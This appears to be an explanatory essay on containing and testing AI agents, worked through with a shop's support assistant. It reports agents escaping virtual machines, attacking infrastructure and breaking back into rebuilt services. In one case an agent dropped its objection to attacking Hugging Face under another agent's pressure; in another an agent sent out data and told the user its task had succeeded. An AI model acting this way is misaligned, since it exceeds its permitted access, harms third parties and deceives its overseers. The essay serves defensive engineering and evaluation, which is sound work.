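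A well-built sandbox may not hold the next generation of agents. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped a virtual machine three times in a test, including after the tester had fully updated the software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorsed the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent, so a stripped-down microVM might do better, but the result makes it risky to rely on any single layer. After its own incident, OpenAI similarly wrote that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust."

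Green agrees with the security engineers that the AI companies have not yet done containment properly, which makes it hard to tell how much the models are to blame. But he also raises a problem that stronger containment would not solve, which is that useful agents need information from the internet, databases and tools. He compares a sandbox with such connections to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The walls force all the traffic through the gate, where somebody still has to inspect it.

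Agents produce far too much traffic for people to read, so Green expects that other models, which he calls wardens, will have to inspect it. A warden would probably be cheaper and less capable than the agent it guards, and its operator would have to trust it. In Green's view, this turns containment back into a version of the alignment problem, the problem of building models that reliably do what their developers intend. Anyone who distrusts the agent has a similar reason to distrust the warden.

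How much this objection matters depends on what has to pass through the gate. The shop's refund compartment needs only an order number and a request type, and ordinary code can check both without a warden. A research agent that reads the web and installs software needs much more, and ordinary code cannot tell whether a page of text is harmless. Strict compartments can therefore provide most of the protection for an agent with a narrow job, but an agent with a broad job will also depend on models behaving well.

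In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the harness and instructions from its ordinary products. However, a rare behaviour can still appear often across hundreds of thousands of runs.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people who see the incident mainly as an alignment failure expect agents to learn to reason covertly and escapes to become more common and more damaging. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think further spending on control (security for AI agents) is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment. They do not consider control a solved problem, and they expect it to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it.

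Better security might have a drawback. In *deepy's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user deepy recommends combining gVisor with a virtual machine and removing services that connect to the internet, which would eliminate the most obvious weak points. But deepy worries that OpenAI would then resume work on more capable models without a better solution to alignment, and without the warnings that relatively harmless escapes provide. This concern is about when to resume development, and doesn't justify leaving a known vulnerability unfixed.

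Green is most worried about agents that never leave their sandboxes. In one exchange during the incident, an agent judged that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", then changed course when another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Personal agents read messages from strangers all day and can send messages too, so Green expects that malicious instructions will eventually spread among them as a worm. Every sandbox could work as designed while this happened, because the agents are meant to read and send messages. Labels that follow data, as in CaMeL and FIDES, could block some harmful actions, but they would also block some of the work that people want personal agents to do.

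## Keeping the system running when a compartment fails

Confining a failure to one compartment does not always keep the service available. If the shop's records compartment crashes and the refund compartment needs it to work, customers get no refunds, even though nothing else has broken.

### Why separation can cause more outages

Suppose the support assistant needs five components to handle a message: the model, the harness and the three compartments. If each works 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, all five work at once

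0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995,

or 99.5% of the time. A single component at 99.9% is out of service for about 9 hours a year, but a service that needs all five is out for about 44. A designer who splits one program into several may therefore contain attacks better and still have more outages.

Separation improves availability only if the remaining compartments can do useful work without the one that failed. If one message in five asks for a refund, the shop can still handle the other four when its refund compartment fails, provided the harness does not wait for every compartment before replying.

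### Bulkheads and cells

In software, a bulkhead is a division that stops a fault in one part of a service from spreading, as a ship's bulkheads stop a leak from flooding the whole hull. One way to build bulkheads is to run several cells, each a complete, separate copy of the service that handles a share of the users. With *k* equal cells, a fault confined to one cell affects 1/*k* of the users, so if the shop runs ten, a message that crashes one cell interrupts support for 10% of customers.

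Cells help contain faults that would otherwise spread, such as a message that crashes every program that reads it. They also let the shop try a software update on 10% of its customers first. Cells do not make faults rarer, so if each cell's hardware breaks down as often as a single large system's would, the average customer loses service just as often as before.

Cells must also be independent. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that interactions between cells create dependencies and reduce the gain in availability. It adds that a complicated service for assigning requests to cells only moves the problem into that service. For agents, each cell needs its own harness, memory, tool servers and credentials. If all ten cells read one notes file, a poisoned entry could affect every customer.

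### Shuffle sharding, for crashes and for compromises

When a fixed cell fails, everyone in it loses service. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes an alternative that the company invented for Route 53, its service for translating internet names into addresses. Attackers often flood such services with traffic, and AWS wanted to keep an attack on one customer from affecting the others.

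The article uses an example with eight workers, which could be servers or queues. If any worker can serve any customer, a harmful request may crash one worker, move to the next and eventually crash all eight. Dividing the workers into four fixed pairs limits the damage to a quarter of the customers. Shuffle sharding also gives each customer two workers, but chooses them from all the possible pairs:

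(8 × 7) / 2 = 28.

If one customer's requests crash both of its workers, only about 1 in 28 of the other customers has the same pair and loses service completely. The rest still have at least one working worker, but their software must try the second if the first does not answer. The chance that two customers share all their workers falls quickly as the system grows. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each domain four, which allows about 730 billion combinations.

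The same overlap is a disadvantage if an attacker takes control of the workers instead of crashing them. Of the 28 possible pairs of workers, 1 is the attacked customer's own, 12 share one worker with it and 15 share none. Customers assigned to those 12 pairs can switch to their other worker after a crash, but switching doesn't stop an attacker who controls the shared worker from reading their data on it.

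| Effect on other customers | Four fixed pairs | Shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Lose all service after a crash | 1 in 4 | 1 in 28 |
| Share a worker with the attacked customer | 1 in 4 | 13 in 28 |
| Can pass a compromise to other workers | No | Yes |

The last row matters because each customer's data connects two workers. An attacker who controls one worker could plant instructions in a customer's saved notes, and that customer's other worker might then read them. With enough customers, these connections link all eight workers, whereas fixed pairs share no customers with each other.

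More workers reduce the overlap but do not remove it. In an example from Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding*, a system has 50 partitions and assigns four to each customer. Two randomly chosen customers then have a 71% chance of sharing no partitions and a 29% chance of sharing at least one.

The shop could use shuffle sharding for workers that store nothing between cases, and it could start each case in a new sandbox with its own credentials. An attacker would then have to escape the sandbox to reach another customer's data. Fixed cells are better for memory and customer records.

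### How Managed Agents recovers from a crash

Anthropic's Managed Agents, the hosted service described earlier, shows how to make the parts of a single agent replaceable. The original single-container design put credentials at risk and also lost a session whenever its container failed. Faults were hard to diagnose because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To learn more, an engineer had to open a command line inside a container that often held a user's data.

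In April 2026, Anthropic described a new design that puts the session log, the harness and the sandbox in separate places. The log permanently records events, including every model call, tool call and result. The harness writes each event to the log as it happens and treats the sandbox like any other tool.

- If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool error to Claude. Claude can decide to try again, and the service builds a new container from a standard recipe.
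- If the harness fails, the service starts a new one, which fetches the session's log and continues from the last recorded event.
- If the log fails, a new harness has nothing to continue from. The design therefore depends on storing the log durably, outside the other two parts.

A new harness reads the recorded results of earlier tool calls, so it does not need to run them again. But if a harness crashed after sending a refund and before recording it, its replacement would have no record of whether the customer was paid. The shop can prevent a second payment by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

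A new container may also lack files that the old one had not saved elsewhere. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that the service checkpoints a container when its session goes idle, which protects work done before the pause. Work done since the last checkpoint could still be lost.

With this separation, tokens for outside tools stay in a vault, so nobody has to copy them into a replacement container. Sessions also respond faster. Previously, every session waited for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. Now the harness starts one only when Claude needs it. The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. Sessions that need no container should also be able to continue when containers are unavailable. Anthropic did not report how often sessions failed before or after the change, so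 the size of the improvement in reliability is unknown.

The first version of Claude Cowork had a similar dependency: if its virtual machine failed, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic fixed this by moving the harness out of the virtual machine. It also moved out locally installed tool servers, partly because updates to the virtual machine had been breaking them.

### Recovering from a compromise

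Restarting a failed part is often enough after a crash, but after a compromise it may bring the attacker back, either because the agent reloads poisoned memory or because the original flaw is still there. The second problem occurred at OpenAI, where agents broke into a rebuilt package service again within about two days.

Restarting an agent from a durable session log can restore a compromise. If a malicious message took control of the agent, the log contains that message, and a new harness that continues from the last event will give it to the model again. In Managed Agents, the harness can select which part of the log to load and edit that part before the model reads it. An operator could use this to resume from a point before the malicious message arrived, but the harness won't do so on its own after what looks like an ordinary crash.

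Suppose a message has taken control of the agent in the shop's records compartment, and the agent has saved a malicious note. A careful recovery has seven steps:

1. **Detect the compromise.** The harness raises an alert because an agent that should read one customer's record has asked for forty.
2. **Isolate the compartment.** The operator blocks its network connections and stops other compartments from accepting its forms, but leaves it running for now.
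3. **Revoke its credentials.** The operator cancels the session's token, because isolation does not stop an attacker from using a stolen copy on another computer.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator copies the session log, the saved notes and the contents of the sandbox before anyone deletes them.
5. **Restore a trusted state.** The operator builds a new compartment from clean software and from notes saved before the compromise.
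6. **Repair the cause.** The shop fixes whatever allowed the agent to request forty records and removes the malicious message from the queue.
7. **Reconnect gradually.** The new compartment handles a few cases under close observation before it takes the full load.

Operators revoke the compartment's token before copying evidence because the attacker could keep using the token while they make the copy. They copy the evidence before rebuilding the compartment because rebuilding destroys the traces inside it. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, a summary of US guidance on handling incidents, recommends confirming that restored systems work normally and considering closer monitoring for some time afterwards.

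The fifth step is difficult because the operator may not know when the compromise began. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) warn in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* that attackers can remain undetected for months or years and that backups can also be compromised. They wrote this guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before agents were common. If the shop keeps seven nightly backups and discovers the malicious note after ten days, every backup contains it. The shop would need an older backup, or a reliable record of where each note came from to remove only the affected ones.

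NIST's guidance also recommends replacing services periodically, without waiting for signs of an attack, because a service that runs for a long time may already be compromised. Starting each support case in a new sandbox does this, and it removes an attacker who has left nothing in memory, even if nobody noticed the attack. Deleting the old sandbox also deletes evidence, so the harness should send its logs elsewhere first.

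Those logs will contain customers' messages and perhaps their addresses. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts who saw a conflict between keeping enough evidence to review incidents and protecting the people it describes. The paper suggests limiting who can read incident records and setting different retention periods for routine data and evidence. The shop could keep a basic list of actions for a year, delete the text of ordinary messages after a month, and let only the staff investigating an incident read the messages related to it.

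### Returning an agent's computer to an earlier state

If the system saves a copy of its state (a checkpoint) before the agent acts, it can undo some damage by returning to that copy (rollback). In guidance quoted by TinyFish, the Australian agency and its partners ask organizations to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains."

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simple sandbox that runs harmless commands immediately, blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, and copies the project folder before running any other command. If that command fails, the sandbox restores the copy. In tests, it restored the folder after all 20 induced failures.

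Installing a package in a 250-megabyte project took 6.51 seconds with the sandbox and 4.69 seconds without it. Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%, but those times imply about 39%. More importantly, the sandbox rolls back changes only when a command reports an error. If an agent deletes the wrong file without an error, the sandbox discards the copy that could have restored it.

A copy of the files also leaves out the memory of running programs, so after a rollback a program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) restore the files and the program's memory together in *DeltaBox*. They found that a typical step changed only 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files, so copying everything each time was wasteful.

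DeltaBox saves files in layers. At each checkpoint, it freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top to receive later changes, so rolling back files only requires switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running program, which shares unchanged data with the original. To roll back, it starts a new program from the frozen copy. It also saves the program to disk in case it has to discard the frozen copy to free memory.

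Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with two products that save whole virtual machines, E2B and CubeSandbox, and with a method that restarts the agent and reruns its earlier commands. The agents were fixing software bugs by trying several approaches, returning to an earlier point when an approach failed.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
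| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| Restart and repeat commands | 313.2 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the model, so saving does not delay the agent. Restoring from disk takes 9.29 milliseconds. Saving and restoring added only 1–2% to the agents' working time, compared with 64–104% for the two products. With overhead this low, a harness could save a checkpoint before every command and keep several, so it could also undo commands that succeed but do the wrong thing.

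DeltaBox is designed for exploring alternatives and is less suitable for removing an attacker. Several attempts at a task share one virtual machine, including its kernel and a program that handles network connections. DeltaBox does not save or restore these shared parts or files outside the project, so rolling back one attempt would not remove an attacker who had taken over the kernel. An operator who suspects such a takeover should discard the whole virtual machine.

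### Emails and payments

Rolling back the agent's computer does not undo what the agent has already sent elsewhere. Yan points out that restoring a snapshot cannot unsend a web request, and Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox cannot undo changes to remote databases.

Rollback can cause an agent to repeat external actions. Suppose an agent refunds a customer, then makes a mistake, and the harness returns it to a checkpoint from before the refund. The agent no longer has any record of the refund and may send it again. The harness should therefore keep its list of external actions where rollback can't change it, and check that list before every payment.

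Both papers suggest compensating for an action with a second one. For example, an agent that has started a rented server can shut it down. This works less well for the shop, which can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse. If the shop emails order details to the wrong person, it can apologize, but the recipient will still know them.

Dong and colleagues also mention delaying outputs, which seems safer for such actions. The harness could hold each email for ten minutes and each refund until the end of the day, and cancel them if an alert arrives first. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a research system that applies a similar idea to files by staging an agent's changes before they become final. A delay helps only if a person or an automated check is likely to notice the mistake before the delay ends.

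### Reduced service for the support assistant

For the support assistant, the shop can plan in advance what each compartment will do when another is missing.

| Lost compartment | What still works | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Logged-in customers can choose an order and a request type on a web form | Messages sent by email |
| Records | The mail compartment sorts messages, and customers receive a standard acknowledgement | Decisions on refunds, except urgent ones that staff make by hand |
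| Refund | The assistant reads messages, looks up records and recommends refunds | Payments |

The web form can replace the mail compartment because both produce an order number and a request type. The form also removes a risk, since no model has to read a stranger's text to get them.

Losing the records compartment is harder to work around. If the refund compartment acted on the mail compartment's form alone, refunds would continue, but a customer's message would be enough to trigger a payment without any check of the customer's history. That would give attackers a reason to crash the records compartment, so a fallback should never have broader permissions than the part it replaces.

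If the refund compartment fails, recommendations can wait in a queue, but they may be out of date by the time it recovers. Staff may have paid some customers by hand, so the compartment should check each order again before paying. If 200 refunds arrive each day and the compartment can handle 300, a two-day outage leaves a backlog of 400 that takes another four days to clear. The daily limit on refunds could slow this further. Staff can raise the limit by a fixed amount for those four days, but removing it would let an attacker hide fraudulent requests in the backlog.

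All three compartments use the same model, so they might also all stop at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The web form would still work, and staff could look up records and approve refunds themselves. Instead of relying on staff, the shop could keep a second model ready, but it would have to test that model as carefully as the first, because the second may be easier to fool.

### When safety and availability conflict

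These fallbacks all fail closed, so a payment waits if the shop cannot check it. NIST's guidance does not treat failing closed as right in every case. Ross and colleagues state that a system may need to operate briefly in an unsafe or insecure state to keep going or restore its functions, depending on what its owners consider most important. They also say that a system should be able to move between normal and reduced service without becoming insecure. The designer therefore has to compare the harm from an unchecked action with the harm from no action.

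For the shop, a simple calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose the average refund is £40, a delayed refund costs the shop £1 in complaints, and *f* is the share of requests that the broken check would have refused. Paying without the check costs £40 × *f* per request, so it is cheaper than waiting only if

*f* < 1/40 = 2.5%.

Once attackers learn that the check is down, they will send more fraudulent requests, and *f* may rise far above 2.5%. Failing open may therefore be the wrong choice even if the check normally refuses only 1% of requests.

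As a compromise, the shop could pay refunds of up to £20 each during an outage, with a total limit of £500. It could then lose at most £500 to attackers. The payment service would have to enforce both limits, because the shop's own check has failed.

In other systems, waiting can be more dangerous than acting. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort patients' messages, and a separate program checks each message for malicious instructions before the agent reads it. If that program fails and the system blocks everything, a message about chest pain may go unread. The hospital could send all messages directly to a nurse until the program works again. Urgent messages would still get through, and the agent would not read any unchecked text. The nurse would have far more to read, so the hospital would need enough staff to handle the extra messages.

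Spare copies can also reduce the conflict, because a second refund check could take over when the first fails. NIST's guidance recommends redundancy but warns that it gives attackers more to attack, and that supposedly different components may rely on the same software libraries. A second check that runs the same code will probably crash on the same message. If the shop keeps an older version as a spare, it has to keep fixing that version's flaws, or an attacker could crash the new check to make the shop fall back on the flawed one.

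## Testing whether the boundaries work

Most security tests for agents send malicious text to a working agent and count how often the attack succeeds. If few attacks succeed, the boundaries may have stopped them, or the model may have ignored the text. Testers can remove this ambiguity with a containment test, in which they assume that an attacker already controls one component and measure what that component can reach.

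### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Fokou's *Parallax* (2026) tested a design in which a separate program checks every action an agent proposes. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused every attack with the checks on or off, so the results didn't show whether the checks worked. A smaller model obeyed harmful requests in a brief trial. A company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore lose protection it thought came from its boundaries.

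Fokou then left the model out and sent harmful actions straight to the checking program.

| Setting | Harmful actions carried out | Legitimate actions wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 280 of 280 | Not applicable |
| Default checks | 3 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest checks | 0 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

These figures probably overstate how well the design works. Early runs showed that the policy had no rules for some credential files and system folders, and Fokou added the missing rules before reporting the results. New attacks would test the repaired policy more fairly. Still, a test that counted only the models' refusals would never have revealed the missing rules.

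When a test uses a live model, it is hard to tell how many attacks a boundary stops, because some fail for other reasons. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to limit which functions an agent could call. Of 358 attacks that had succeeded without the limits, the kernel stopped 233 (65%) by refusing a call the attack needed. Thirty-five still succeeded, using only functions the task required. The remaining 90 failed without any such refusal, for example because the model did not follow the malicious instruction that time. Crediting the kernel with every failed attack would have put its success rate at 90%. The researchers also replaced the model with a script, to represent an attacker in full control of the agent.

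The test program can be wrong too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that an attack success rate of 62.8% against one small model fell to zero after the researchers fixed how their test program delivered and scored the attacks. The model had read the malicious text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. A containment test therefore needs a control run with the boundary switched off, to confirm that the test script does the intended damage.

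### A containment test for the support assistant

The shop could test its assistant in seven steps:

1. **List what must never happen.** For example, no case may open two customers' records, no refund may exceed the order's price or go to a different card, and total refunds may not exceed the daily limit.
2. **Build a harmless copy.** The copy uses invented customers and a payment account with no real money, but the same boundaries as the live system.
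3. **Replace one component with a script.** The script attempts everything on the list, as well as misusing the actions that the component is allowed to take.
4. **Run the control.** The shop switches the boundary off and confirms that the script causes harm.
5. **Run the test alongside ordinary cases.** The shop switches the boundary back on and records the first boundary the script crosses, then any later ones.
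6. **Recover.** Staff follow the recovery plan until the assistant works correctly again.
7. **Move the script to the next component and repeat.**

The second step matters because tests can cause real damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one of the Anthropic tests that mistakenly had internet access. The model published a malicious software package in what was meant to be a simulation, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The copy still needs real boundaries, because simulated and real runs in Qishuai Jing's study of separated duties gave similar totals but often gave different results for individual attacks.

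The shop has to test every component because a strong outer boundary can hide a weak inner one. If the mail compartment's form rejects all free text, a test attack that starts with an email will never reach the refund limits.

| Component under the script's control | What the script attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail compartment | Name a stranger's order, add free text to the form, open a customer record | The harness rejects the form, and no record opens |
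| Records compartment | Read a second customer's record, recommend too large a refund | The database refuses the read, and the refund compartment uses the price it looked up itself |
| Refund compartment | Pay too much, pay another card, pay twice | The payment service refuses |
| Harness | All of the above | Only the limits in the database and payment service still hold |

If the refund compartment's price limit is code inside that compartment, it will stop a test script that replaces only the model, but a script that replaces all the compartment's code can skip it. The shop should run both scripts and, if the second gets past the limit, move the limit to the payment service.

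Recording the order in which failures occur helps the shop decide what to repair. Suppose the mail script gets an instruction into the form, the records agent follows it, and the refund compartment pays the wrong amount. Someone who saw only the payment might lower the refund limit and leave the form open to the next attack.

### Five measurements

| Measurement | What the shop counts |
|---|---|
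| Damage | Money wrongly paid and records wrongly read or changed |
| Detection time | Time from the first forbidden attempt to an alert that reaches staff |
| Recovery time | Time from the alert until the assistant works correctly again |
| Completed work | Share of ordinary cases that finish correctly during the test |
| Wrong denials | Share of permitted actions that the boundaries refuse |

Damage means actions that took effect. A US government evaluation described in *Compositional Threat Analysis* counted malicious actions that models attempted, even when the models' tools blocked those actions. That is a reasonable way to measure a model's weakness, but it would make a boundary that blocked every malicious action look useless.

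Damage depends partly on detection time. Suppose the script can send a £40 refund every ten seconds, and the payment service allows £10,000 a day. If staff stop it after five minutes, the shop loses £1,200. After about 42 minutes the daily limit stops the payments, so any further delay in detection doesn't add to that day's loss.

Staff should get their alerts from the harness or another component outside the agent. In the one successful attack on a leading model that *Silent Failures* recorded, the agent sent out the data and then told the user only that the ordinary task had succeeded. *Silent Failures* also recommends checking whether the operator learns about blocked attacks, since a blocked attempt may be the only warning before a successful one.

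Zhan, Forough, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both damage and completed work in a paper on containing faults in teams of agents. Their system, Airlock, is different from the virtual-machine design of the same name described earlier. It records which agents have read which data. When an alert identifies bad data, Airlock stops the actions that the data could have influenced. The researchers planted faults in a team's work and compared Airlock with the standard controls of A2A, Google's software for connecting agents.

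| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, pausing all affected agents | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, choosing the least disruptive set of blocks | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. If the test had measured only harm, cancelling everything would have scored as well as Airlock.

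Every run in the comparison included a correct alert, so the comparison did not measure detection. In a separate test, Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, typically within about 0.2 seconds. Scale was a bigger problem. When the researchers spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central log fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided harm after the alert. The shop should therefore also run its test at the volume of its busiest day.

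In a smart-home version, Airlock's log matched a separate record of what the lamps did for all 1,870 changes. The shop can likewise compare the log with the payment service's records, which the assistant can't alter.

### What two reviews found missing

In a search of work available up to June 2026, Jing and colleagues found that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, although serious failures often cross several. They also found little systematic work on recovery after an attack reaches memory or other shared state. They want tests to record which boundary was crossed first, which were crossed later, the eventual effects, and how much useful work the system still does. They also recommend checking whether records of where data came from survive when an agent summarizes the data. If those records are lost, a policy that relies on them may treat text from an untrusted source as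 trusted.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers published from 2023 to 2026 on the security of the environments in which agents act, and put each into one of 17 categories. Thirty-one of the papers date from 2025 or 2026.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Access control and capabilities | 6 |
| Escape tests and other adversarial benchmarks | 6 |
| Isolation | 5 |
| Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools | 4 |
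| Weak policies in use; changes between check and use; identity and credentials; systems-security arguments; foundations of prompt injection | 2 each |
| Harness comparisons; records of actions; network limits; analysis of agents' code; unrequested actions; add-on packages; jailbreaks; safety awareness | 1 each |

Because isolation and access control lack shared tests, a designer also can't tell whether combining them would stop more attacks. Research on two other related problems is split too, with papers on one not citing papers on the other. In the first, an agent checks a file or web page and then acts after it has changed. One study reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8% of runs. In the second, a tool changes after somebody has approved it, as happened with an outside tool server in Azure SRE Agent. Rashidi argues that checking again immediately before use could help with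 both. To test for the first problem, an employee at the shop could refund an order by hand just after the refund compartment has checked it, and see whether the customer gets paid twice.

All the enforcement methods in the review rely on a correct policy. A containment test can catch some policy mistakes if different people write the policy and the list of forbidden outcomes. If one person writes both, the same oversight may appear in each.

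Rashidi's search was not exhaustive and inferred several gaps from missing citations and comparisons, so some of the missing work may already exist. Some of the gaps look easy to close. Researchers could test the access-control systems that other teams have built against existing collections of attacks and unrequested actions.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Containment tests cover only a limited number of runs, but when an agent writes a complete plan in advance, software can check every path through the plan before the agent acts. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds this check to CaMeL, in which a model writes its plan as a short program before reading untrusted text.

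CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states and possible steps between them. It marks which tool each step calls and whether the tool's inputs come from a trusted source. A model checker then checks every path through these states against the required properties. If a path violates one, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan.

The properties include two important types. A safety property requires that something forbidden never happens. For the shop, one might be

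AG(refund → ownership checked),

where AG means "at every step on every path". A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as

AG(case opened → AF(refunded or refused or sent to staff)),

where AF means "eventually, on every path". An assistant that never answered anybody would satisfy the first rule and break the second.

Liveness is harder to test than safety in a running system. A single wrong refund proves a safety property has failed, but a case that is still open after a week might be resolved tomorrow. If the shop adds a deadline, such as 24 hours, a test can show a definite failure. Waiting isn't necessary with a model checker, which can find a path on which the case never closes.

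Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of a benchmark's 28 CaMeL policies before execution, but the other six depended on facts available only at runtime. CaMeLoT also rejected all seven unsafe plans for handling security alerts, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers wrote each plan to break a particular rule, so the result shows which rules CaMeLoT can express but doesn't measure how often it would catch mistakes in practice.

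Much remains outside the proof:

- CaMeLoT does not know values that appear only at runtime, such as who may currently read a document.
- It treats tools as black boxes. It can prove that a plan calls the refund tool, but not that the customer receives the money.
- It ignores the conditions on loops and branches and assumes that any of them might run, so it may reject a safe plan.

A plan can also pass every check and still not do what the user wanted. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT allowed such a plan on 22 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeLoT can derive some requirements from the user's request, but it identified the exact set of required actions for only 85 of the 97. The proof also holds only if the harness runs the plan as written and enforces its boundaries, so the shop still has to test both.

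### Testing again after every change

A test result applies only to the configuration in place at the time. OpenAI's rebuilt package service, for example, kept agents off the internet for only about two days.

OpenAI now plans to test its isolation regularly by using its own models to find weaknesses in software, supporting services and configuration, including combinations of weaknesses that a test of one system would miss. Automated probes will also check whether controls still work. OpenAI has begun with its existing security teams and is moving towards continuous attacks by agents. It has not published results, so the plan shows what OpenAI considers necessary but not how well it works.

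A short calculation shows the value of frequent tests. Suppose a gap opens at a random moment, tests run every *T* days, and each test finds the gap with probability *c*. On average, the gap stays open for

*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2) days.

If monthly tests each find half of all existing gaps, a gap goes undetected for an average of 45 days. With equally good daily tests, the average is 1.5 days. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the gap. A fixed script that misses a gap on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday too, so the tests need to vary.

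Using models as testers adds variety to the tests, especially if those models differ from the agent's own. The shop could run its fixed script after every change and use different testers less often.

### Failures that nobody imagined

Defenders can test only the failures they think of, but this limits a containment test less than it limits a list of attacks. The shop does not have to guess how an attacker might take over the mail compartment, because the test starts after that has happened. The shop does have to know every connection the compartment has, including indirect ones such as OpenAI's package service. Testers should therefore put the script in shared services as well as in the compartments.

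Outsiders can also find flaws that the designers missed. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, Rashidi reports, contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organizers accepted only attacks that crossed a security boundary during ordinary use and excluded jailbreaks that merely changed what a model said. Several attempts used flaws that the companies already knew about. Tests can also come from reports of real accidents, and one project in the review collected 290 such reports from 13 agent systems.

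Running a system can expose mistakes nobody was looking for. Qishuai Jing found four defects by running tests and none by reviewing the design. One defect made the system stricter than intended, so it did not show up in the overall attack figures.

The shop can also rehearse recovery without telling staff what has gone wrong. If staff can isolate the compartment, revoke its credentials and restore service before they know the cause, the same plan may work for a failure nobody predicted.
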